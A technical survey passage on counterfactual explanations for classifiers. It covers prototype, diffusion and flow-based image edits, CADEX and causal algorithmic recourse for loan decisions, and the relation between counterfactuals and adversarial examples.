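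Hvilshøj and colleagues found that an almost entirely black image got a better IM2 score than a readable 8, probably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct. IM1 can also be misleading, since some classes are easier to reconstruct than others. In one case, a counterfactual 7 scored twice as well on IM1 as a counterfactual 0 that looked just as realistic. Both scores also depend on pixel scaling. When Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the pixel range from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1], IM2 for the same prototype counterfactuals rose from 0.0053 to 0.0194, so comparing values from papers with different scaling is meaningless.

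They proposed a check that needs no autoencoder, which is to ask a second classifier whether it agrees with the new label.

| Method, on MNIST | IM1 | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' gradient search | 0.99 | 73.38% |
| Prototypes | 0.99 | 37.71% |
| Generative network | 0.88 | 93.13% |

This is the most damaging result for prototypes. A counterfactual can correctly explain one classifier even if another labels it differently, but most good classifiers should label an image as a 9 if it really looks like one. Hvilshøj and colleagues ran the prototype method with its software's default settings, so tuning might have helped. The generative method also explained a different classifier from the one used for the other two methods.

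On photographs of faces, IM1 was 0.98 for the gradient search, 0.99 for prototypes and 1.03 for the generative network, so the most realistic images scored worst. The second classifier agreed with 32.84% of the prototype counterfactuals and 89.91% of those from the generative network.

Researchers still use IM1 despite these problems, for example in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026). *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes both scores but warns about uneven reconstruction and the effort of training an autoencoder for every class. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2022) recommends inspecting counterfactuals directly as well as scoring them.

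### Prototypes in recent benchmarks

Recent comparisons disagree about the method's strengths. In Furman and colleagues' benchmark, it produced the second-sparsest counterfactuals, after DiCE, among methods that explain single inputs. It was also the slowest, averaging 474.4 seconds, compared with 11.7 for a method based on a generative autoencoder. This is consistent with the original results, since Van Looveren and Klaise measured how much a prototype speeds up their own search and didn't time it against other methods.

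*Fair Recourse for All* includes a "prototype-guided" method, presumably this one, and reports much worse results than Furman and colleagues. On census data, the method found valid counterfactuals for only 53.8% of people in one demographic group and 37.5% in the other. On medical records for Alzheimer's disease, about 92% of its counterfactuals were valid, but they changed around 16 features each, while DiCE changed one or two. The settings may explain some of the difference, because validity depends on the strength of the pull when there is no prediction loss, and sparsity depends on β.

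The limits of the pull toward a prototype are clearer on a simple dataset. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) tested several methods on Blobs, an artificial dataset of separate clusters. The prototype counterfactuals were all valid, but they scored 0.00 on a measure of plausibility, while the paper's own method scored 1.00. This is probably because the search keeps the smallest change that works. When the classes are far apart, that change can end just over the boundary, in the empty space between the clusters.

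Other researchers have kept prototypes but changed how the search uses them. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) uses the prototype term to speed up its search. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2025) learns several clusters for each class and follows a path through the encodings from the input to each cluster of the desired class. Points further along a path are more typical of the desired class but less like the input, so the user can choose where to stop instead of always getting the first point past the boundary.

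## Generative models that fill in or edit images

Blurring or greying out part of a photograph removes an object, but it also produces a picture unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If a grey rectangle covers a goose and the score for "goose" falls, the cause may be the missing bird or the rectangle itself. Prototypes are one way to keep altered inputs plausible, but for photographs most researchers now use generative models, which are networks trained on many images to produce new ones like them.

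### Filling the hole with plausible content

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, ask what a classifier would return if it had not seen a region at all. The exact answer is an average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

p(c | x_visible) = E[ p(c | x_visible, x_hidden) ]

Here x_visible is the part of the image that remains, and E averages over plausible contents x_hidden for the rest, sampled from a generative model. Chang and colleagues mainly used CA-GAN, a ready-made network that fills holes in photographs with texture that matches the surroundings. They also hid random pixels in 1,000 images, which should leave the object recognisable. The classifier gave the correct class a much higher probability when CA-GAN filled in the pixels than when they were replaced with blur, noise or an average colour, so these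 simpler fillings themselves lower the score.

The mask z contains only 0s and 1s, where 1 keeps a pixel and 0 leaves it to the generator. If φ(x, z) is the filled image and s_c is the log-odds of class c, log(p/(1 − p)), then the smallest region whose removal lowers the score minimises

E[ s_c(φ(x, z)) + λ‖1 − z‖₁ ]

and the smallest region that preserves the score minimises

E[ −s_c(φ(x, z)) + λ‖z‖₁ ]

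(The paper prints the two penalties the other way round. The first search would then delete the whole image and the second would keep all of it.)

These averages run over random masks. Each pixel has its own probability of staying. The program draws a batch of masks, fills the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. The final probabilities form the saliency map. Fong and Vedaldi's masks can partly delete a pixel, which leaves a generator no clear hole to fill. Chang and colleagues preferred the preserving version because a search can lower one class score by raising any of the other 999, which leaves a lot of room for adversarial patterns.

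A comparison of fillings used a measure from Dabkowski and Gal that crops the image to the marked region, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. Lower scores are better, and a small crop that keeps a high class score gets a low one. On 50,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet classifier, generated infill scored −0.021 and blur scored 0.766 with the same search. But the maps from generated infill were worse at locating objects, with an error of 57.0% against 51.6% for blur. They often mark only part of the object, and sometimes include its surroundings, such as the net around a tench in one picture.

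The generator accounted for only part of the improvement. When Chang and colleagues added it to Fong and Vedaldi's search, the result on 1,000 images improved from 1.097 to 0.535 at the best setting, while their full method reached −0.092.

Generated infill can also make important evidence seem unimportant. If a mask covers the goose's body but not its head, a good generator may paint in another body, and the score stays high. The formula measures what the body adds to the rest of the picture, but someone looking at the map could easily conclude that the classifier ignores bodies.

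### Steering a diffusion model

Infill doesn't aim at a target class. Most recent methods that do so use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. In training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

As t rises, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the image gradually disappears. The network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy image x_t. To generate a new image, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards. At each step it removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.

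A classifier can steer this process. If μ is the average of the next, slightly cleaner image and Σ is its variance, the program replaces μ with

μ + Σ · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

where y is the target class. The gradient pushes every step towards images that the classifier assigns to y, while the diffusion model keeps them realistic.

Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on noisy images, so their gradients at x_t are of little use. The usual remedy is to solve the first formula for x₀, using the predicted noise in place of ε, and run the classifier on that estimate of the clean image. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023), 95% of the images edited for ConvNeXt, a large and accurate image classifier, reached the target class with the estimate, compared with about 37% without it.

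### One method step by step

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, turn this into a method for editing a given photograph.

1. The program adds noise to the original up to step 100 of 200. The overall layout survives, but the details can still change.
2. It estimates the clean image and computes two gradients, g_c for the log-probability of the target class and g_d for the L1 distance from the original.
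3. It scales both to length 1 and combines them:

   g = 0.1 · g_c/‖g_c‖ − 0.15 · g_d/‖g_d‖

Because of the scaling, the same two weights work for different images and classifiers.
4. It shifts the average of the next image by Σ‖μ‖g, draws that image, and returns to step 2 until no noise is left.

With ordinary classifiers, these steps made changes that were hardly visible, much like adversarial examples. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes. Gradients from such robust classifiers tend to change visible features, such as fur or stripes. If the robust classifier's gradient is within 30° of the explained classifier's, the program uses the robust one. Otherwise it turns the robust gradient towards the explained classifier's until the angle is 30°. The step then points along 0.87v + 0.5w, where v is the direction of the explained classifier's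 gradient and w is the direction of the part of the robust gradient at right angles to v. The target score still rises at 87% of the fastest possible rate, but a substantial part of each change comes from the robust classifier rather than the one being explained.

The main comparison used ImageNet photographs and a robust ResNet-50, which needs no helper.

| Method | Confidence in target class | LPIPS | FID |
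|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues | 0.932 | 0.35 | 17.6 |
| Direct search over pixels | 0.945 | 0.20 | 25.6 |
| Blended Diffusion | 0.825 | 0.58 | 27.9 |

LPIPS measures how much an edited image differs from its original. It compares a network's internal features because pixel differences match human perception poorly. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures realism by comparing the features of a set of edited images with those of a set of real ones. Lower scores are better for both. The diffusion edits were the most realistic, but they changed the images more than the direct search did.

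Twenty people also judged the images. They found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of the diffusion edits, 48.4% of those from the direct search and 38.7% of those from Blended Diffusion, an earlier editing method. But they called only 34.7% of the diffusion edits realistic, compared with 52.2% for Blended Diffusion. Augustin and colleagues point out that participants could call an image realistic even if it didn't show the target class.

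Väth and colleagues tested the version with the helper on 300 ImageNet photographs and seven classifiers. For similar pairs of classes, such as cheetah and leopard, its counterfactuals were valid for 95% of images with ConvNeXt and 90% with Swin-L, another accurate network, both at an LPIPS of 0.29. Only 45% were valid with SimCLR, which learned its features without labels. With less similar target classes, validity fell by 23 percentage points for ConvNeXt and 35 for Swin-L.

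### Edits confined to a region

A valid and realistic edit can still be hard to interpret. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method turned into a bulbul. The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so a viewer can't tell which change mattered to the classifier.

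The method changes only the pixels in a chosen region, which the user can draw or the program can select. To select it, the program scores each pixel's importance to the classifier, adds up the scores in small squares, and keeps the highest-scoring squares until they cover a set share of the image, such as 5%. The generator starts from the photograph with a hole in it instead of noise, so the classifier has real surroundings to work with. Editing only the jay's head and then only its body gives two explanations, each with a known location for the decisive change. But the generator still determines what appears there, and if it alters the beak and the eye together, the location alone can't separate their effects.

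*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) also uses a saliency method to choose which region to edit. It prunes the gradient of the classifier being explained, so it does not need a robust helper classifier.

A fixed region works poorly for some changes, such as a mouth widening into a smile, so *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) chooses the region again at every step. For smiles, it updates the 5% of pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest and resets the rest to a noisy copy of the original. It builds on DiME, an older method that runs a complete denoising process inside each step. MaskDiME replaces that inner process with the one-step estimate of the clean image, which makes it more than 30 times faster than DiME.

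The mask matters as well as the speed-up. On CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset, the faster estimate alone changed the classifier's smile prediction in only 55.2% of images, with an FID of 95.76. Stronger guidance raised the share to 100% and lowered the FID to 15.94. Adding the moving mask then lowered the FID to 0.71. DiME changed the prediction in 97.2% of images, with an FID of 3.17.

FID overrates methods that leave most of a photograph unchanged, because the unchanged pixels are real. A stricter version compares edited versions of half the images with the other half. On ordinary FID, the score of Guo and colleagues is 44% lower than the next-best method's (0.71 against 1.27), but on the stricter version it is only 17% lower (3.29 against 3.97).

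ImageNet is harder, as these results for zebras and sorrels (chestnut horses) show.

| Method | Valid | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.0% | 222.9 |
| Augustin and colleagues | 57.8% | 33.1 |
| Sobieski and colleagues | 94.7% | 8.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | 99.7% | 32.5 |

The moving mask gives slightly higher validity, but the fixed region gives far better realism. Guo and colleagues attribute some of their difficulty to noisy gradients, which can misplace the mask when there are many classes.

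### Learned routes between classes

Guided diffusion requires the classifier's gradient at every step for every image. Flow matching does most of this computation during training. A network learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which each pixel should change as one image turns into another.

Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, train such a network on pairs of real images. Take x₀, which the classifier puts in class y₀, and x₁, which it puts in y₁. On the straight line between them, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, the correct velocity is always x₁ − x₀, so the network v minimises

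‖v(x_t, t, y₀, y₁) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Sevellec and colleagues pair each image with the most similar one in a batch from the target class, because random pairs would teach the network to make needless changes, such as turning a thin, slanted 4 into a thick, upright 9. A second loss term penalises the network when the classifier doesn't return the target class, with more weight as t approaches 1. After training, a single network can convert any class into any other by following the velocity once from start to finish.

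An earlier flow method, *LeapFactual* (2025), is less direct. It moves a compressed version of the image back towards noise under the old class and forward again under the new one, often several times. *CounterFlow* works directly on pixels, which avoids compression errors. Sevellec and colleagues report that it equals or beats earlier methods in quality with a fraction of the computation. Their examples come from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny photographs), which are both much simpler than ImageNet.

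Flow matching lets edits be made with less computation but doesn't determine which edits should count as small. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that when the distance measure is poor, a powerful generator can produce a realistic image that both the classifier and the measure get wrong, which is an adversarial example without visible noise. They measure distance with the internal features of robust networks, which are less affected by small changes that people can't see.

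They also search for a whole path of images instead of just the final one. If z₀, …, z_T are the generator's codes for the images on the path, g(z_i) is an image and h_k(g(z_i)) is its features in layer k of a robust network, the path should minimise

E = ½ Σ_i Σ_k (w_k/δt) · ‖h_k(g(z_{i+1})) − h_k(g(z_i))‖²

where w_k corrects for the size of each layer and δt = 1/T. Squaring favours short, even paths. Two steps of length 5 contribute 25 + 25 = 50, while steps of 2 and 8 contribute 4 + 64 = 68. The shortest path under a given measure of distance is called a geodesic.

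The search begins with a path from the original to any real image of the target class. At first it adjusts only the images in between. Then it lets the endpoint change too, with a penalty for missing the target class. It periodically cuts the path at the closest image that has the target class, which moves the endpoint back towards the original. Zaher and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three image datasets. But their measure is biased, because it treats changes as small if robust networks don't respond to them and large if they do, while an ordinary classifier may respond to quite different changes.

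### Changing one property at a time

Many classifiers now consist of a small final layer on top of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, edit images through the foundation model's representation. They train a diffusion model to turn representations back into pictures, and they use a "dictionary" of directions that each stand for one property. An edit is then a single addition,

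z′ = z + δ_k · v_k

where z is the representation of the image, v_k is a direction and δ_k is how far to move. The program limits δ_k to the range found in real data and then generates the picture. Since this takes no gradients, it is up to 2,000 times faster than leading gradient-based methods.

Moving along one direction at a time also separates properties that tend to occur together. In CelebA, faces labeled "blond" are often female and wearing heavy makeup, so the smallest change that flips a classifier's prediction can alter hair, makeup and apparent gender together. Restricting edits to one region doesn't help much here, because these properties overlap in the image.

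Bender and colleagues tried their method on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. They ranked directions by how many edits changed the classifier's answer, counting only edits that also changed the intended property in the finished image. A direction for railway tracks ranked near the top, with 40 such edits. They learned nothing about the decision from the direction most active in these photographs, "trains". Reducing the classifier's dependence on tracks raised its average accuracy across groups of images with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors.

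### Whose reasons does the picture show?

The main objection to all these methods is that the generator may make changes that are irrelevant to the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises sheep only by their wool. A generator asked to turn a goat into a sheep may add wool, remove the horns and put a green meadow in the background, because sheep in its training photographs usually look like that. The edited picture is valid and plausible, but only the added wool affects the classifier. Kelly and colleagues describe this as explaining one black box with another. Better generators make the problem harder to notice because the irrelevant changes look more realistic.

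Väth and colleagues have the clearest evidence that the meaningful changes can come from the robust helper rather than the classifier being explained. They ran the method of Augustin and colleagues on an untrained network with random weights, and other classifiers still assigned 14% to 23% of the edited images to the target class. Without the robust helper, this fell to between 0% and 4%, so the helper had produced nearly all of the meaningful change. Väth and colleagues recommend checking validity, which would have rejected these images because the random network never assigned them to the target class.

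But the check can't remove the helper's influence from valid edits. For ConvNeXt, four other classifiers assigned 28% to 54% of the edited images to the target class. Without the helper, the edits were still valid for 83% of images, but the other classifiers' figures fell to 1% to 20%. Much of what made the images look like the target class was therefore unnecessary for changing ConvNeXt's classification.

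A convincing edit doesn't require a classifier. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) train a generator on two sets of medical images, such as scans of healthy people and of patients, and separate what the sets share from what distinguishes them. Swapping only the distinguishing part turns a healthy scan into a diseased one. He and Gori consider it an advantage that a classifier's biases hardly affect the result. That may be true for studying a disease, but someone auditing a classifier wants to see those biases. A milder form of this criticism applies to *CounterFlow*, because its main training term teaches it every typical difference between two classes, whether or not the classifier uses them.

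Limiting an edit to one region narrows down what could have changed the label. If only the jay's head has changed, the branch and the caption can't be responsible. Sparsity helps in a similar way, especially when a method tests changes separately. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) shows a classifier that switches from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair gets darker or when a beard appears. A single picture with both changes would leave the beard's role unclear. If adding the beard alone switches the label, the classifier responds to the beard or to something else the generator changed along with it.

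Another option is to plant a shortcut and check whether the explanation reveals it, as Hvilshøj and colleagues did with coloured pixels in the corner of digit images. This tests the objection most directly, because it shows both unnecessary and missed changes. The railway tracks are weaker evidence because nobody planted them, although the gain in accuracy suggests that the classifier had been relying on them.

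Some methods avoid using a separate image generator, or generate no image at all. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) works in the classifier's feature space and treats the decision boundary as a mirror, so the counterfactual is a kind of reflection of the original. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) subtracts a concept such as "license" from an image's representation and checks whether a classifier still classifies the image as private. This avoids the visual errors a generator can introduce, but it leaves no edited image to inspect.

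### Smaller changes in medical images

Kelly and colleagues edit an image using pixel values from another patient's image that were sufficient for the classifier's diagnosis of that image. They compared these edits with those of two generative methods, a diffusion model and a GAN (a generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones). An edit succeeded if it changed the diagnosis and stayed within a set distance of the original image.

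On brain scans, their method succeeded for 85% of images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on photographs of skin it succeeded for 67% within 0.48. It did better than both generative methods at short distances. At longer distances on the skin images, the generative methods succeeded more often, but some of the diffusion model's edits showed a completely different sample, and others were not confined to one area.

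The GAN's results fit the objection well. Its edited images were much more alike than the originals, which suggests that it had learned one standard transformation and applied it to every image. Measured pixel by pixel, each edited brain scan differed more from its original than 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset differ from each other. An overall shift in brightness could account for some of that difference, but a doctor would still struggle to find the decisive change.

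An edited image can stay close to the original and still give an unfaithful explanation. Kelly and colleagues' program transfers only the brightness values, not their arrangement, so a patch with the right values in the wrong pattern may change the diagnosis for a new reason. This weakens their claim that every change can be traced to evidence the classifier has used before. The method also needs a varied set of diseased images to borrow from, and they have yet to test whether clinicians find the results useful.

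## Adversarial examples limited to permitted changes

A refused loan applicant needs a counterfactual with changes she can make. Moore and colleagues search for one with CADEX (Constrained Adversarial Examples), a method adapted from adversarial attacks. An attacker changes an image in small steps that raise the score of a wrong class until the classifier returns that class. CADEX changes a person's record in the same way but limits which features may change and in which direction. There is a separate dispute about whether adversarial examples can explain anything.

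### The search step by step

CADEX works on neural networks whose gradients the program can compute.

1. The program measures how far the network is from returning the target class y* and takes the gradient of that loss with respect to the input:

   Loss = −log p(y* | x),  g = ∂Loss/∂x

   Here p is the probability that the network gives to the target class. Subtracting a little of g from x raises p.

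2. It blocks forbidden directions. A domain expert gives each feature i a number C_i, which is positive if the feature may only rise, negative if it may only fall and 0 if it may do either. The program keeps g_i if

   C_i > 0 and g_i < 0, or C_i < 0 and g_i > 0

   and otherwise sets it to zero. The signs are opposite because the program subtracts the gradient. (As printed, the rule freezes every feature with C_i = 0, since neither condition can then hold. It should keep g_i in that case too.)

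3. It ranks the remaining features by the size of g_i and builds a mask m, with a 1 for the top n features and a 0 for the rest. Skipping the first few features in the ranking gives an alternative explanation.

4. It changes the input with x* ← x* − Adam(m ∘ g), where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Adam is a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each feature separately.

5. It updates the categories. Each category has its own column, with a 1 for the person's own category and a 0 for the others, and these columns can take fractional values during the search. If the second-highest column in a group rises above a threshold, which Moore and colleagues set to 0.2, the program sets that column to 1 and the others to 0.

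6. It makes a clean copy of the record, with whole numbers for ordered features such as the number of existing loans and exactly one category per group. If the network assigns the copy to the target class, the program returns it. Otherwise it takes another step, up to a fixed maximum.

The mask guarantees that at most n features change, whereas an L1 penalty only encourages few changes. But the algorithm as printed builds the mask once, from the gradient at the original input. A network's gradient can change sign during the search, so a feature that is only allowed to increase could later fall below its starting value.

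The paper's abstract also mentions range constraints, but none of the printed steps imposes one. *ElliCE* (2026) describes the usual remedy, projection, which after each step moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. A one-way limit is a range that starts at the person's current value, so an age can't fall below that value at any point in the search.

### The loan with some changes ruled out

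The bank's score is z = 2a + b − 5, where a is income in units of £20,000 and b is years in the job. The gradient of the loss is g = −(1 − p) · (2, 1). The applicant at (1, 1) has p = 0.12, so g is about (−1.76, −0.88), and both features should rise. If only one may change, the program picks income because its gradient is larger in magnitude.

| Permitted changes | Nearest grant (a, b) | L2 distance |
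|---|---|---|
| Both features | (1.8, 1.4) | 0.894 |
| Income only | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Years only | (1, 3) | 2 |
| Both, with income at most 1.5 | (1.5, 2) | 1.118 |
| Both, with each at most 1.5 | None | – |

If income is capped at 1.5 (£30,000), it contributes at most 3 to the score, so years must rise to 2 to make up the rest. If years are also capped at 1.5, the best possible score is −0.5, so the bank refuses her whatever she does.

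CADEX may not find the nearest point where the loan is granted, because its loss has no term for distance. It stays close to the original only by starting there and stopping as soon as the class changes. Plain gradient descent would reach (1.8, 1.4), but Adam's adjustment gives both features equal steps here, so the search crosses the boundary near (1.67, 1.67), at a distance of 0.943. The fixed mask can also make the search fail. If the mask lets only income change and income is capped at 1.5, the score stays at −1, even though waiting another year as well would get her the loan.

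### Ten attempts per applicant

Moore and colleagues tested CADEX on the German credit dataset, which describes 1,000 people who applied for loans. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 15 neurons on 80% of the records. For each person in the training set they ran ten searches, skipping between zero and nine of the top-ranked features, and repeated this with limits of 5, 7 and 10 changed features. Age and the number of dependants could only rise.

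Most people received at least three or four valid explanations from the ten attempts. Moore and colleagues show the counts for each limit as a histogram but don't state what share of people received none. They note that a search can fail because the mask removes the directions that lead across the decision boundary.

Their example is a 27-year-old woman who had been in her job for less than a year and whom the network refused a loan for a new car. They give three explanations:

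- She is 29.31 years old, borrows less over a shorter period with slightly lower instalments, and has no current account instead of an overdrawn one.
- She is a single man aged 31.09 with four to seven years in the job, property and slightly lower instalments.
- She has four to seven years in the job and wants a used car.

Moore and colleagues could produce a counterfactual that changed sex to male for every woman the network refused, and they concluded that the network was biased. This is a good reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. In their example, the dataset combines sex and marital status in one feature, and four other features also changed. Changing sex alone would be a clearer test.

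In one of three comparisons, CADEX's counterfactuals were much closer to the original records than the nearest person in the training data with a different classification. This is unsurprising, since a search can stop just past the decision boundary, while the training set has only 800 people to choose from.

The second comparison was with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the features. In over 93% of cases, at least one feature that CADEX changed had a SHAP value of zero. Moore and colleagues infer that SHAP misses important features. However, a case counted even if only one of as many as ten changed features had a value of zero, and SHAP has a different purpose, which is to measure how much the current values contributed to the output.

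The strongest result is that 86.1% of the explanations also changed the decision of a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) trained on the same data, so most of the changes weren't specific to one network.

Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, compared ten methods on 22 datasets. CADEX changed the class of 90% of 3,925 records, the most of any method. They then counted only realistic counterfactuals, which had to keep numbers within the range of the data, have one category per group and preserve known relations between features. CADEX's share fell to 66%, still the highest. Its handling of categories helped most on datasets that mix numbers and categories, where it produced realistic counterfactuals for 597 of 1,000 records, compared with 114 for the second-best method.

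On purely numerical datasets, CADEX found counterfactuals for 1,443 of 1,598 records, but only 670 when the results had to be realistic, compared with 981 for the best method. The missing range limits probably explain much of this. CADEX's counterfactuals were also farther from the originals, at an average L2 distance of 4.3, versus 0.75 for Growing Spheres, which searches outwards from the original record.

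### Actionable, sparse or plausible

Mazzine and Martens tested whether the altered record was realistic, not whether anyone could get there from the original one. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define that second property exactly. Let A(x) be the set of changes that a person with features x could make. A counterfactual x + δ is actionable if δ is in A(x), and the best one solves

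min over δ in A(x):  cost(δ; x),  such that f(x + δ) = y*

A feature is immutable if no change in A(x) alters it, and conditionally immutable if this is true only for some people. For example, having a PhD is conditionally immutable because people can earn a PhD but can't lose one.

A sparse change may not be actionable. Replacing "female" with "male" or raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million changes only one feature, but most people could do neither. A plausible change may not be actionable either. Many people have a high credit score, but nobody can set their own score directly. An actionable change may also be implausible. The loan applicant may be able to reach (1, 3) by waiting, although few borrowers have so little income after three years in a job.

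The right limits also depend on the purpose. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to let sex change, while someone advising an applicant needs to keep it fixed.

Ustun and colleagues can also prove that no permitted change works, for example when both of the loan applicant's features are capped at 1.5. Their method, which works for linear classifiers, puts the permitted values on a grid and uses integer programming, an exact method for problems with discrete choices. In their experiments, it found the easiest change or proved that none existed in under 0.1 seconds. A failed CADEX search does not rule out a permitted change that works, because a different mask might have succeeded.

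### Records that no action produces

The third explanation for the 27-year-old stays within CADEX's limits, which allow her age to rise but not fall, because it leaves her age at 27. But it also adds at least three years in her job, which she can't gain without getting older, so no action leads to that record.

This is an instance of Karimi and colleagues' objection that changing one feature in the world changes others. Freezing the affected features doesn't help. For example, people can't set their credit score directly, but it may rise when they save more. A mask that freezes the score rules out this indirect change.

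Their reply is to search over actions instead of altered records:

min over permitted actions A:  cost(A; x),  such that f(x_A) = y*

Here x_A is the person's record after the action and all its consequences. To compute it, they use a structural causal model, which has an equation h_i for how each feature depends on its causes. If feature i isn't part of the action, its new value is

x_i + h_i(causes after the action) − h_i(causes before it)

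so the person keeps whatever made her differ from the equation's prediction in the first place.

Suppose that each year in the job raises the loan applicant's pay by £2,000, or 0.1 units. After t more years her score is −2 + t + 2(0.1t) = −2 + 1.2t, so she needs to wait only 1.67 years. Her record is then (1.17, 2.67). The counterfactual (1, 3) would require her to wait two years without a pay rise.

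Karimi and colleagues also tried this on the German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the classifier considered risky, the search that ignored causes recommended waiting six years. The causal search recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which by their equations would also shorten the repayment period from 24 to 22 months. They calculated that this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people, advice that ignored causes required on average 39% more effort for one classifier and 65% more for another. These figures assume that their causal diagram and the linear equations they fitted to it are correct.

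A single action can also change several features directly. For example, a new job may change both income and length of employment. The applicant's new job doubled her income but reset her length of employment from one year to zero. Karimi and colleagues leave such actions to later work.

### How much causal knowledge advice requires

The causal approach requires knowing which features affect which, by how much, and that no hidden factor influences several of them at once. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that if an action affects other features, no amount of data can in general guarantee its result without the true equations relating the features.

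Their proof uses two models that no experiment can tell apart. In simplified form, each person has a hidden number U, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. After a certain action, a feature becomes U in one model and K − U in the other. Across a population, the feature is spread evenly from 0 to K in both models, so the results look identical. But for a person whose U is 0, one model predicts 0 and the other predicts K. Telling the models apart would require seeing the same person both with and without the action.

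They therefore settle for actions that will probably work. If the causal diagram is known but the equations are not, they consider many equations that fit the data and require

average score ≥ 0.5 + γ · (standard deviation of the score)

where a larger γ demands a wider safety margin. Alternatively, they estimate the average effect of an action on similar people, which requires no assumption about the form of the equations but says less about the individual. von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, allow for hidden common causes when features have discrete values. They calculate upper and lower bounds on an action's expected effect and recommend it if even the lower bound is enough.

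The causal diagram may be uncertain too. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each diagram fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under either and takes only slightly more effort.

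Requiring an action to work under every diagram leaves some people without advice. In a simulation with 20 features, Li and colleagues found an action for 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251 of them. When they relaxed the requirement, 436 people received an action but it worked for only 184, so the success rate fell from 74% to 42%.

### What recourse methods have kept

Recent methods still use many of CADEX's techniques. Li and colleagues, for example, specify which features may change, follow gradients and project each value back into its permitted range. They apply these limits to actions and calculate the other features' values from the causal models.

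*Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) uses fixed rules, rather than a full causal model, to represent some consequences of changing a feature. For example, adding two years of account history also adds two years of age. A similar rule for employment would have excluded the third explanation for the 27-year-old. Like the work of Ustun and colleagues, the paper aims to certify when no permitted action can change the decision.

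*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mask but gives each person her own, because one applicant may be able to raise her income while another can't. People can also rank the features by how hard each is to change, which alters the penalty on each action.

Budde and colleagues tested these masks on simulated loan data with four changeable features, choosing the masks at random instead of using real people's preferences. A search that knew the true equations and accepted only plausible results found valid advice for 95.9% of people when all four features could change. The share fell to 53.9% with two changeable features and 22% with one. A trained network that favoured plausible results but didn't require them gave valid advice to 83.6% of people with one changeable feature, but only 25.8% of its results were plausible.

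## How counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples

CADEX finds explanations with a technique that attackers use to fool classifiers, and Wachter and colleagues themselves called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". This suggests an argument against counterfactual explanations in general:

- A counterfactual and an adversarial example are both inputs close to the original that the classifier puts in another class.
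- The same optimisation finds both.
- Adversarial examples explain nothing. An image that looks unchanged but gets a new label only leaves people puzzled.
- So counterfactuals explain nothing either.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the apparent gap between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples an "explanatory divide". Anyone who thinks counterfactuals explain something has to reject one of the argument's premises or find a difference that the argument leaves out.

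### How an invisible change flips a linear classifier

Adversarial examples don't require a deep network. Suppose a linear classifier labels colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each photograph has 150,528 inputs, all between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. It answers "cat" if the score is above 0.

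Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest possible change to an input is 1/255, which nobody can see. Raise every input with a positive weight by 1/255 and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. The score then rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

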